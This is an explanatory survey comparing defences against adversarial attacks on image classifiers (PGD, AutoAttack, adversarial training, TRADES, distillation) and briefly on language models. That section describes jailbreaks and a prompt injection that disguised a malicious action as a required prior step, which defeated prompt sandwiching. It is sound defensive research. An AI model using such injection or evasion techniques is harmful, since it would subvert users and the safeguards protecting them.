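# Comparing defences against adversarial attacks by attack samples needed, changes to the model, accuracy lost and resistance to adaptive attackers

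## How models are attacked and the four questions to ask of a defence

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning models and of defences against them. The best-known attacks use adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong answer, usually by a change too small for a person to notice. For example, a classifier may label an altered photograph of a dog as a cat, even though the photograph looks unchanged to a person. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that imperceptible changes to an image could switch a network's prediction more or less at will. Other networks often misclassified the same altered images, even networks trained on different images.

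The problem also occurs outside the laboratory. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists stop signs that vision systems misclassified as speed limit signs and altered images that sent autonomous vehicles into the oncoming lane. The taxonomy also covers attacks that corrupt a model's training data. Adversarial examples instead target a trained model in use, and the taxonomy classifies them as "evasion".

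Anyone choosing among the many proposed defences for a working system will want to know four things: whether building the defence requires attack samples (adversarial inputs that the defender generates or collects), whether it modifies the protected model, how much it reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, and whether it holds up against an attacker who knows about it. Because of how the attacks work, these questions don't have simple yes-or-no answers.

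### Why a tiny change is enough

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers (three colours per pixel), each between 0 for dark and 1 for full brightness. One of the simplest image classifiers multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. It labels the image "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. In this example, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01.

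Now let an attacker change each number by at most 8/255, or about 0.031. (Image files usually store brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, so this is eight steps on that scale.) The attacker raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one, or the reverse to push the total down. A single change moves the total by 0.031 × 0.01, about 0.0003, which is nothing. But all 3,072 changes push in the same direction:

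3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

An image with a score of +0.5, which the model comfortably classifies as a cat, ends up at −0.46 and is classified as a dog. The real shift would be slightly smaller, since pixel values already at 0 or 1 may have no room to move.

Random noise of the same size, which raises or lowers each value by 8/255 with equal probability, has a much smaller effect. Most of the changes cancel, so the typical shift is only about 0.017, some 55 times smaller than the attack's. A classifier can therefore be almost immune to random noise and still be highly vulnerable to an attacker who knows its weights.

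Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general rule that the score shifts by the budget times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs. The same small change to each pixel therefore shifts the score more when an image has more pixels. They attacked a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. A budget of 0.25 per pixel, which is large but leaves the digits legible to people, raised the error rate to 99%.

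Goodfellow and colleagues argued that modern networks, though not single weighted sums, behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply, but this is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found more bends in a network's output along the attack direction than along random directions, which contradicts the assumption of local linearity. The sum above is probably best taken as an intuition for why many small changes add up, not as a full account of deep networks.

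The theory is firmer for at least one case, convolutional networks (the classic design for images) with random weights. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that, with probability at least 0.95, a single well-aimed step flips such a network's decision. For typical inputs, the length of that step is, up to a constant factor, the length of the input divided by the square root of its number of values. For an input with 3,072 values, that is about 1/55 of the input's length, up to the same constant. The proof covers untrained networks with a fixed number of layers and smooth internal functions, so it doesn't settle what training could achieve. But it makes it hard to attribute adversarial examples to bad training data alone.

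### Gradients and projected gradient descent

To attack a deep network, the attacker has to know which way to change each pixel, and the gradient gives that direction. Training uses a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The training program computes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and the list of these sensitivities is the gradient. The attacker can do the same for pixels by keeping the weights fixed and computing how the loss would change if each pixel value changed slightly. For the cat-and-dog classifier, this pixel gradient is essentially the list of weights.

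Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method uses the gradient once, moving every pixel value by the whole budget in whichever direction raises the loss. On a linear classifier, no attack within the budget does better. On a deep network, the gradient changes along the way, so one big step can overshoot. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) popularised a version with many small steps, called projected gradient descent (PGD).

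PGD starts from the original image or a random point close to it. The attacker computes the gradient there and moves every pixel value a small step up or down, according to the sign of its entry. If a value has now strayed further from the original than the budget allows, the attacker pulls it back to the limit (this is the "projection"). Then the whole thing repeats, often a hundred times or more. In symbols:

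x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ]

Here x(t) is the image after t steps, y its correct class, L the loss, ∇L the gradient with respect to the pixels, α the step size and Π the operation that pulls the image back. The word "descent" is a bit confusing, since the attacker is increasing the loss.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and kept reaching nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. PGD was still the standard benchmark attack in late 2025, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

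### What the attacker may do and know

Comparing defences means little without a threat model, the stated assumptions about the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides these assumptions into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one, such as "harmless" for a piece of malware.

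For images, the attacker's capability is usually defined by a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make, and the size of a change is commonly measured in one of two ways. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, as in the example above. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An l2 budget of 0.5, common for images of this size, lets the attacker change all 3,072 values by about two brightness steps each, or change a single value by half the brightness range. Against the cat-and-dog classifier, the best attack with that l2 budget shifts the score by only 0.28. The attacker therefore can't change the classification of the image with a score of +0.5 using an l2 budget of 0.5, but can with an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

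Neither norm describes real attackers very well, since someone tampering with a road sign doesn't measure changes in brightness. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this but still defend the norms, because a model that fails against tiny, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too. Passing these tests is therefore necessary but not sufficient for robustness to realistic attacks.

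A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and the full details of the defence, and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. A transfer attacker crafts the adversarial example on a stand-in model, without querying the target, and hopes that it will also fool the target. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, consider transfer attacks the most realistic of the three, because companies guard their weights and can limit the number of queries. They ran nine transfer attacks across 181 models and found that attackers did better when the stand-in and the target were both defended or both undefended, so concealing whether a model is defended can help protect it.

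Carlini and colleagues nevertheless want defenders to assume an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works, except for small replaceable secrets such as fresh random numbers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a lower minimum, in which the attacker should at least know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to query the model. Secrecy may well protect a system for a while, but a robustness figure that depends on it is no longer valid once attackers learn the secret. A good white-box result also covers attackers who know less.

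### AutoAttack and the adaptive attack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show that PGD also has two weaknesses. The first is the step size, which the user has to choose and can choose badly. The second is the usual loss. When a network is nearly 100% confident in the right class, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero, leaving PGD no direction to follow. Adversarial examples still exist, but the attack can't find them, which researchers call gradient masking.

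AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with a loss that doesn't shrink as the model's confidence grows. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces an error. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The settings never vary, so anyone can run AutoAttack and get comparable numbers.

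One of their test cases shows why four attacks are better than one. Xiao and colleagues had reported that their defended classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, still gave correct answers 52.4% of the time under attack. Croce and Hein measured the following:

| Attack | Answers still correct |
|---|---|
| None | 79.28% |
| FAB | 79.28% |
| PGD version, usual loss | 39.99% |
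| PGD version, new loss | 32.34% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% |
| All four, worst result per image | 18.50% |

Someone who had tested with FAB alone would have concluded that the classifier was invulnerable.

Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a "minimal test", which is fair because it runs the same way against every defence. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. If the defence is a detector that rejects suspicious images before they reach the classifier, an ordinary attack may fool the classifier but trigger the detector. An adaptive attacker might instead pick a normal photograph of another class and alter the input until the network's internal response to it matches the response to that photograph, which many detectors fail to catch. If the defence adds randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If it contains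 a cleaning step that gradients can't pass through, the attacker can often compute the gradients as though that step did nothing.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) used these well-known techniques, which other researchers had already developed, to get past thirteen published defences. Nearly all of the defences had already faced some kind of adaptive test. The new attacks were mostly simpler than those in the papers that proposed the defences. They required someone to read each defence closely and ask where it might break, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no program can do this automatically. AI systems have become much better at research since 2020, so that conclusion may not last, but a standard test suite still can't replace this close reading.

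### Putting the four questions

**Does it need attack samples?** The question is whether the defender needs them to build the defence, since every defence needs them for testing. Random noise is not a substitute. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit-recognition network on images with random noise added, and it still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial examples, against 89.4% with no such training. Training on attack samples brought the error down to 17.9%.

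Defences that need attack samples differ in how many they need and how often. A defender can collect a fixed set once, but it will only represent the attacks that existed at the time. In adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues practise it, the defender attacks the current state of the network at every training step. This keeps the samples up to date, but with ten PGD steps per image, training takes roughly eleven times the computation. Other defences may need a few samples just to set an alarm threshold. A useful answer therefore gives the number of samples, the attack they came from and whether the defender must keep making them.

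**Does it modify the model?** A defence may retrain the model to change its weights, or leave the weights alone and add a component in front that cleans or screens inputs. It may also only read the network's activations, the intermediate values between input and output, which changes nothing but requires access to the inside of the model. For someone who runs their own model, these differences mainly affect cost. A customer who rents a model over the internet can put a filter in front of it but usually can't retrain it or see its activations, which rules out the other two kinds of defence. A comparison should record the access each defence requires, any retraining, and the extra computation per input.

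**How much accuracy does the model lose?** Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, unattacked inputs that the model classifies correctly. The loss is the drop from an undefended model's clean accuracy, so it depends on which undefended model is used for comparison. Fenaux and colleagues report average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 94.02% for twelve undefended models and 87.72% for 66 defended ones. The two groups contain different networks, so some of the 6.3-point gap may be due to the networks rather than the defences.

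A defence can even improve accuracy on clean inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues' large digit network had an error rate of 1.14% with ordinary training and about 0.78% with adversarial training, while a smaller network with ordinary training had 0.94%. Adversarial training therefore gained 0.36 points over the same network and 0.16 over the smaller one. Recognising handwritten digits is an easy task, so this result is not a reason to expect a gain on other tasks. For detectors, clean accuracy does not capture the whole loss, so the comparison also needs the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that the detector wrongly flags.

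**Does it withstand an adaptive attacker?** For classifiers, the measure is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. An untried attack could lower this figure but not raise it, so a published robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. Certified robustness instead gives a lower bound, because it mathematically guarantees that no change within a stated size alters the prediction.

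The threat model matters as much as the effort. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and 64% against transferred ones, and both figures are valid measures of its robustness under different assumptions about the attacker's access. Extensive random testing doesn't solve the problem. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas an attacker searches for it deliberately. So a robustness figure should come with its budget, the attacker's access, and some account of who tried to break the defence and how hard. Making an attack slower doesn't count for much, because a model is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

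### The same questions for language models

Most attacks on language models use text rather than altered images. A jailbreak is a prompt by which a user, acting as the attacker, gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in a document, web page or tool output that the model reads and then follows. The attacker is whoever wrote the hidden instruction, and the user is usually the victim.

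Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue persuasively that the problem is harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models than it was for images. There is no natural budget for the attacker's changes. Limiting the change to an image makes sense because turning a photograph of a cat into one of a dog isn't an attack, but a language model should never produce weapon instructions, so an attacker may use any prompt of any length. Gradients also help attackers less, because text is made of separate words, which can't be shifted by 8/255 as pixels can. People still tend to find better attacks than optimisation programs do.

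The distinction between standard and adaptive attacks applies almost unchanged to language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) complain in *The Attacker Moves Second* that researchers typically test defences for these models either on a fixed list of attack prompts or with weak optimisation programs not designed with the defence in mind. They examined twelve defences, including prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps to it. Ready-made injections from a benchmark succeeded against this defence as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search that adapted its wording to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful injection presented the malicious action as a step the model had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, and repeating the user's request does nothing to prevent that.

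Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish those with full access to it, those who can see the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and those who can see only the finished text.

Attack samples are now jailbreak prompts or injected instructions, which a defender can collect from past incidents or generate with another model. A defender can modify the model by training it further, but can also screen its inputs and outputs or restrict what the surrounding software lets it do.

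No single measure replaces accuracy. Rando and colleagues note that a defence can make a model perfectly safe by refusing every request. The loss of usefulness therefore shows up as harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses and, for models that act on a user's behalf, tasks they no longer complete. Both measures depend on which requests and tasks the tester chose.

Robustness is measured as an attack success rate, the share of attempts or attacked tasks in which the attacker gets the intended result. For prompt injection, success can be quite easy to determine, for example by checking whether the model sent the stolen file. For jailbreaks, someone has to decide whether an answer was harmful. Researchers usually leave that to another language model, and many of these automatic judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is useless. A difference between two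 published jailbreak success rates may therefore come from the judges rather than the defences.

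## Adversarial training of image classifiers

Researchers have studied adversarial training more than any other defence for image classifiers. It trains the network on new attacks against its current weights, so the defender must be able to retrain the model and needs new attack samples throughout training. The defender can trade accuracy for robustness, or the reverse.

### The objective and one training step

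Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replace each image's loss with the largest loss that an attacker could cause within the perturbation budget:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the formula, θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct class and δ for the attacker's change. S is the set of all changes within the budget, L is the loss and E is the average over images. For each image, the attacker picks the change that raises the loss most, and training picks the weights that minimise the average of these worst losses. If the exact maximum loss for an image were close to zero, no change within the budget would fool the network on that image. PGD only approximates this maximum, so adversarial training gives no such guarantee.

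For CIFAR-10, one training step goes like this:

1. The training program draws a batch of images and moves each one to a random point within 8/255 of the original.
2. It runs seven PGD steps of size 2/255 on each image against the network's current weights.
3. It feeds the altered images to the network and computes the loss using the original, correct labels.
4. It computes the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights and changes the weights slightly to reduce it.

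The next time the same photograph comes up, the program attacks it again from a new random point.

Changing the weights also changes which attack is best, so the last step might not make progress on the min-max problem. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient at the worst-case image still points in a useful direction. Real networks aren't smooth and PGD finds only approximate worst cases, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, though, the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

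The network also has to be big enough for adversarial training to work. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training made the same networks accurate. A robust decision boundary has to go around a whole box of possible changes at each image, rather than a single point, so it needs a more complicated shape.

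### What the inner attack costs

Ordinary training needs one forward pass (for the loss) and one backward pass (for the gradient) per image. Each PGD step adds another such pair, so seven steps make eight pairs and ten steps make eleven. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the computation for a ten-step training iteration at nine times that of an ordinary one. This is a little below eleven, probably because the attack steps can skip the gradients for the weights. Once trained, the network runs as fast as an undefended one of the same size.

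Adversarial training uses a very large number of attack samples. A run of 100 passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images produces five million attack samples. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 500 million samples, using ten attack steps to generate each one.

Faster variants cut the number of passes. "Free" adversarial training computes the gradients for both the weights and the pixels in a single backward pass and updates both at once, so the attack adds almost no computation. Another variant keeps a separate attack but limits it to one large step from a random start, which needs two pairs of passes instead of eight or eleven. Faster training need not reduce robustness much. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests published defences with AutoAttack, Mądry and colleagues' network has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, compared with 41.47% for a "free" network of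 the same design and 43.21% for a smaller network with one-step training.

However, one-step training can fail through "catastrophic overfitting", which Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) describe in *SORA*. Accuracy against PGD collapses to nearly 0% within a few epochs, while accuracy against the one-step attack rises sharply, sometimes above clean accuracy. They argue that a fixed step always lands at about the same distance from the original image, so the network learns to resist attacks at that distance but not at smaller ones. One such network did badly against one-step attacks of size 2/255 but well against those of size 6/255.

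Their method adjusts the step size according to how much the gradient changes direction between the starting point and the attacked image, which the program can calculate from passes it already makes. On PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, plain one-step training gave 0.42% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, two earlier remedies stayed below 2%, and their method gave 35.54%. A defender who uses one-step training to save computation should therefore check the finished network with a multi-step attack, since accuracy against a one-step attack can be very high even when the defence has failed.

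### TRADES and the weight on robustness

The min-max objective has no separate term for unaltered images, so it gives the defender no direct way to decide how much clean accuracy matters. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, built a method called TRADES around that decision. A network can fail on an attacked image for two reasons. Either it already misclassifies the original, or it gets the original right but the decision boundary is so close that the attacker can push the image across. The share of images on which an attack can succeed is therefore exactly

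robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

TRADES puts a term for each into the loss:

min over f of E [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the network's output for the original image and f(x′) is its output for an altered version within the budget. The left term is the ordinary training loss. The right term is large when the attacker can make the two outputs differ, and 1/λ sets its weight. The right term doesn't contain the correct label y, so a defender can also compute it for unlabelled images.

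Zhang and colleagues trained a fairly small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with different weights and attacked it with 20 PGD steps and a budget of 0.031, almost exactly 8/255:

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The higher the weight, the more clean accuracy is lost for each point of robust accuracy gained. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6.0. On handwritten digits, raising it from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by just 0.25 points, presumably because the task is much easier.

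Zhang and colleagues reported 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% robust accuracy with a larger network and a weight of 6. A later evaluation with AutoAttack lowered the robust figure to 53.08%.

### Progress on CIFAR-10 since 2018

RobustBench lists each defence's AutoAttack result and also the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has produced. The figures below are the lowest known ones, for a budget of 8/255 (0.031 for TRADES):

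| Year | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | with extra unlabelled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | larger network, extra images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

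Much of the improvement came from data. In the 2020 work, the same network design trained without extra images reached 85.29% clean accuracy and 57.14% robust accuracy, so the extra images added 5.8 points of clean accuracy and 8.7 points of robust accuracy. More recent entries mostly use synthetic images from generative models. Bartoldson and colleagues used seven synthetic images for every real CIFAR-10 image, and a model they trained on synthetic images alone still reached 93.27% clean and 71.7% robust accuracy.

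Their 73.71% was still the highest figure on the leaderboard in April 2026, apart from one AutoAttack result that a stronger attack has since lowered. This may partly reflect a lack of new submissions. In July, Bunzel (2026) noted in *VanillaBench* that RobustBench's newest model dated from 2024, so better results may exist elsewhere.

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to hundreds of training runs of different sizes, and the curves flatten near 90% robust accuracy. Reaching 90% would take about 10^30 operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Better training methods could change the amount of computation needed, but the limit seems to come partly from the test.

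To check this, they took the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the altered versions, and the team judged 727 invalid because the picture no longer clearly showed its labelled class. Leaving these out raises the model's robust accuracy to 79.49%. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. If people classified all the other test images correctly, they would average about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling. Three judges from the team is a small sample, but a budget of 8/255 doesn't always seem as harmless to human eyes as researchers usually assume.

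### How much accuracy the defence costs

Training the same network with and without adversarial training is the cleanest way to measure the accuracy lost. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training, a loss of 7.9 points. TRADES with a weight of 6 lost 10.4 points.

Few papers report such a pair, which is Bunzel's complaint. VanillaBench compares the clean accuracy of 186 robust models from RobustBench with several undefended references. One of these is an undefended network of the same design, or of a related design where no figure for the same one exists. The benchmark covers CIFAR-10 with two budgets, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). The last three columns give the average loss in percentage points:

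| Images and budget | Robust models | Against matched design | Exact matches only | Against best known classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 7.59 | 7.92 | 12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 3.50 | 4.04 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 17.47 | 13.96 | 29.47 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 8.52 | 8.52 | 17.88 |

The matched-design losses range from 3.5 to 17.5 points, but the 17.5 is probably too high. Bunzel's CIFAR-100 reference for WideResNet-70-16 works out at 95.34%, exactly the figure VanillaBench uses for the same network on CIFAR-10. An undefended network from the same family, WideResNet-28-10, reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so the CIFAR-10 figure seems to have been used by mistake. The exact matches avoid this problem and give a loss of 14.0 points, but only ten of the 38 models have one.

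These averages also include many old models. For the best current model, the accuracy lost depends almost entirely on which undefended model it is compared with. That model, by Bartoldson and colleagues, has 93.68% clean accuracy, which is 1.1 points below the undefended model that RobustBench lists for comparison (94.78%) and 5.8 points below the best known CIFAR-10 classifier (99.50%). The gap varies even when the undefended network's design stays the same. RobustBench's undefended model is a WideResNet-28-10, and VanillaBench lists 96.0% for that design, which would make the gap 2.3 points.

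The ideal comparison would be with Bartoldson and colleagues' own network, trained normally on the same synthetic images, but Bunzel found no published accuracy for an undefended network of that design. A loss of roughly 1 to 2 points is probably the better estimate of the effect of adversarial training itself, though it may be too low because the undefended networks had far less training data. The 5.8-point difference is more relevant to someone choosing a classifier to deploy, who could pick the best one available. The robust model misclassifies 6.3% of ordinary images, while the best classifier misclassifies 0.5%, about one-twelfth as many.

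### Is the trade-off inherent?

Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that even ideal training would not remove the trade-off, and built an artificial example to show how this can happen. Zhang and colleagues give another example, which is short enough to work through here.

Suppose each input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the attacker may move it by up to 0.1. The range is divided into ten strips, each 0.1 wide, whose true labels alternate between negative and positive. A classifier that labels every strip correctly makes no errors on ordinary inputs. But every input lies within 0.1 of a strip with the other label, so the attacker can always change the answer, and the classifier's robust accuracy is zero. For instance, 0.34 is positive, but moving it to 0.29 makes the answer negative. A classifier that always answers "positive" is right only half the time, but no attack can change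 its answer, so its robust accuracy is 50%. The most accurate classifier is therefore not the most robust one, however much training data is available.

The argument is valid, but it depends on the attacker's allowed changes being large enough to alter the true class. A photograph of a cat usually still shows a cat after a change of 8/255, so a perfect classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust on it. Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid images, about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set, give a rough idea of how often photographs behave like the strips. For the other images, the trade-off more likely comes from limited data, limited networks or the training method, and better training could reduce it.

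One such response is to use more data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes robust self-training, in which an ordinary, accurate model labels extra images and the robust network trains on both the original and the extra images. In the version that builds on TRADES, the robust network is trained to match the ordinary model's labels on the extra images, both before and after an attack. The leaderboard supports using extra data in general, since extra images raised both clean and robust accuracy in the 2020 pair of entries.

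Another approach changes what the network has to learn. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examines training images so close to the decision boundary that an attacker could flip their labels with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Weakening the attacks on these images during training hardly affected the final robustness, and a suitable strength improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on the other images badly reduced robustness. If this holds up, part of the usual accuracy loss is unnecessary. The paper also proposes letting the network's internal response change with the input as long as the final label stays the same.

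*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), an older entry on RobustBench, shows how modest such gains can be. A fairly direct comparison is a 2021 entry that used the same two network designs and the same number of synthetic images. On the smaller network, the 2022 method had 1.3 points higher clean accuracy and 0.3 points higher robust accuracy. On the larger one, its clean accuracy was 0.5 points higher, but its robust accuracy was 0.9 points lower.

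### Attempts to avoid the cost

MixedNUTS combines the outputs of two finished networks, a robust one and a more accurate undefended one, without further training. On CIFAR-10 it reaches 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. A single robust network trained on 50 million synthetic images, as many as the robust half of MixedNUTS, reaches 93.25% and 70.69%. The trade-off is even better on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench lists MixedNUTS at 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust, against 75.22% and 42.66% for the most robust single network, so it gains 7.9 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.9 points of robust accuracy. However, it has to run two large networks on every image. The robust figures come from an adaptive version of AutoAttack run by the method's own inventors, so an outsider might still lower them, but of the attempts described here this one has held up best.

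MeanSparse has done worse. It takes a network that has finished adversarial training and adds an operation that removes small deviations of the network's internal values from their averages. Added to Bartoldson and colleagues' model, it seemed to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% under AutoAttack. The new operation interferes with gradients, however. An attack that replaces it with a smoother stand-in when computing them brings the figure down to 73.10%, below that of the original model. RobustBench shows the same pattern for two other networks with MeanSparse:

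| Network | Without MeanSparse | With it, AutoAttack | With it, tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 2023 network, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| 2023 network, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the apparent gain came from making the attack's job harder, and the network itself became no more robust.

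The drop was far larger for defences with dummy classes, an idea from the same group as *Robust Alignment*. These defences double the classifier's outputs, pairing "cat" with "dummy cat", for example. The classifier is trained to label clean images of cats "cat" and attacked ones "dummy cat", and in use both labels count as "cat". The network then doesn't have to treat clean and attacked images identically, which should in theory ease the trade-off. The leading version reached 88.81% clean accuracy and 58.61% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which looks excellent for a small network.

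Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, found that AutoAttack targets the wrong output. For an image of a cat, it tries to raise any other output above "cat", and the easiest to raise is "dummy cat", which still counts as correct. Their attack lowers both outputs at once, concentrating on whichever is currently higher. It cut robust accuracy to 32.01% with 100 steps and to 29.52% with 1,000. After only three steps, it had reduced accuracy more than AutoAttack does in 4,900. The robust accuracy of two other dummy-class defences fell from 57.18% to 31.32% and from 50.18% to 39.83%.

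With a weight of only 0.2 on robustness, TRADES gave a network of the same type 89.56% clean accuracy and 37.71% robust accuracy under PGD, compared with that 29.52%. A stronger attack would probably lower the TRADES figure by a few points, but it would still be higher. The dummy classes seem to offer no benefit that a defender couldn't get by reducing the weight on robustness.

### Attacks that were not part of training

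Adversarial training generalises fairly well to new attack algorithms if the budget stays the same. The large TRADES network was trained only against PGD, and its robust accuracy was 3.5 points lower against AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free search, than against PGD.

There is less evidence on other budgets. Mądry and colleagues tested their networks with l-infinity budgets smaller and larger than the one used in training. Accuracy at smaller budgets was at least as high as at the training budget, but for handwritten digits it dropped sharply at budgets slightly above it.

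The effect of changing the norm is harder to predict, because neither of the usual budgets covers all the changes the other allows. Altering every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an l2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the common l2 budget of 0.5. An l2 attacker can't make a change that large, but can use the whole budget on one value and change it sixteen times as much as any value changed in training. Mądry and colleagues' digit network stayed quite accurate against l2 attacks with budgets as large as 4.5, but they tested this only with PGD, so the true robustness may be lower.

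Zhang and colleagues exclude rotations, translations and deformations from their threat model. Rotating a photograph slightly can change many pixel values by far more than 8/255, though people still recognise the picture easily. The min-max objective can in principle include such changes, since S may be any set of changes, but the defender has to think of them before training and find an attack that searches them well.

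## Defensive distillation and the masking of gradients

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed defensive distillation, which needs no attack samples, whereas adversarial training uses millions. Defensive distillation barely reduces accuracy, and at first it seemed to stop nearly every attack. It failed within a year, in a way that explains much of how researchers now test defences.

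### Training on soft labels

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Defensive distillation adds a temperature T to this function:

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i, and the sum runs over all classes. Ordinary networks use T = 1, and a higher temperature evens out the probabilities. If an image has logits of 4 for "7", 1 for "1" and 0 for "9", the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7% at T = 1, but 34.1%, 33.1% and 32.8% at T = 100.

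The defence has four steps:

1. The defender trains a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 20 or 100.
2. The defender runs this network on the training images at the same temperature and records its probabilities as "soft labels". A badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1".
3. The defender trains a second network of the same design on the soft labels, again at the high temperature.
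4. The second network goes into use, with the temperature set back to 1.

Papernot and colleagues hoped that soft labels would stop the second network from becoming overconfident and make its output change more smoothly around each image. The defender has to train two networks, but the second runs as fast as an undefended one.

They tested it with an attack that changes a few pixel values by a large amount, up to 112 values per image, to get a particular wrong answer. They made 900 attempts on each network, using CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits:

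| Training temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

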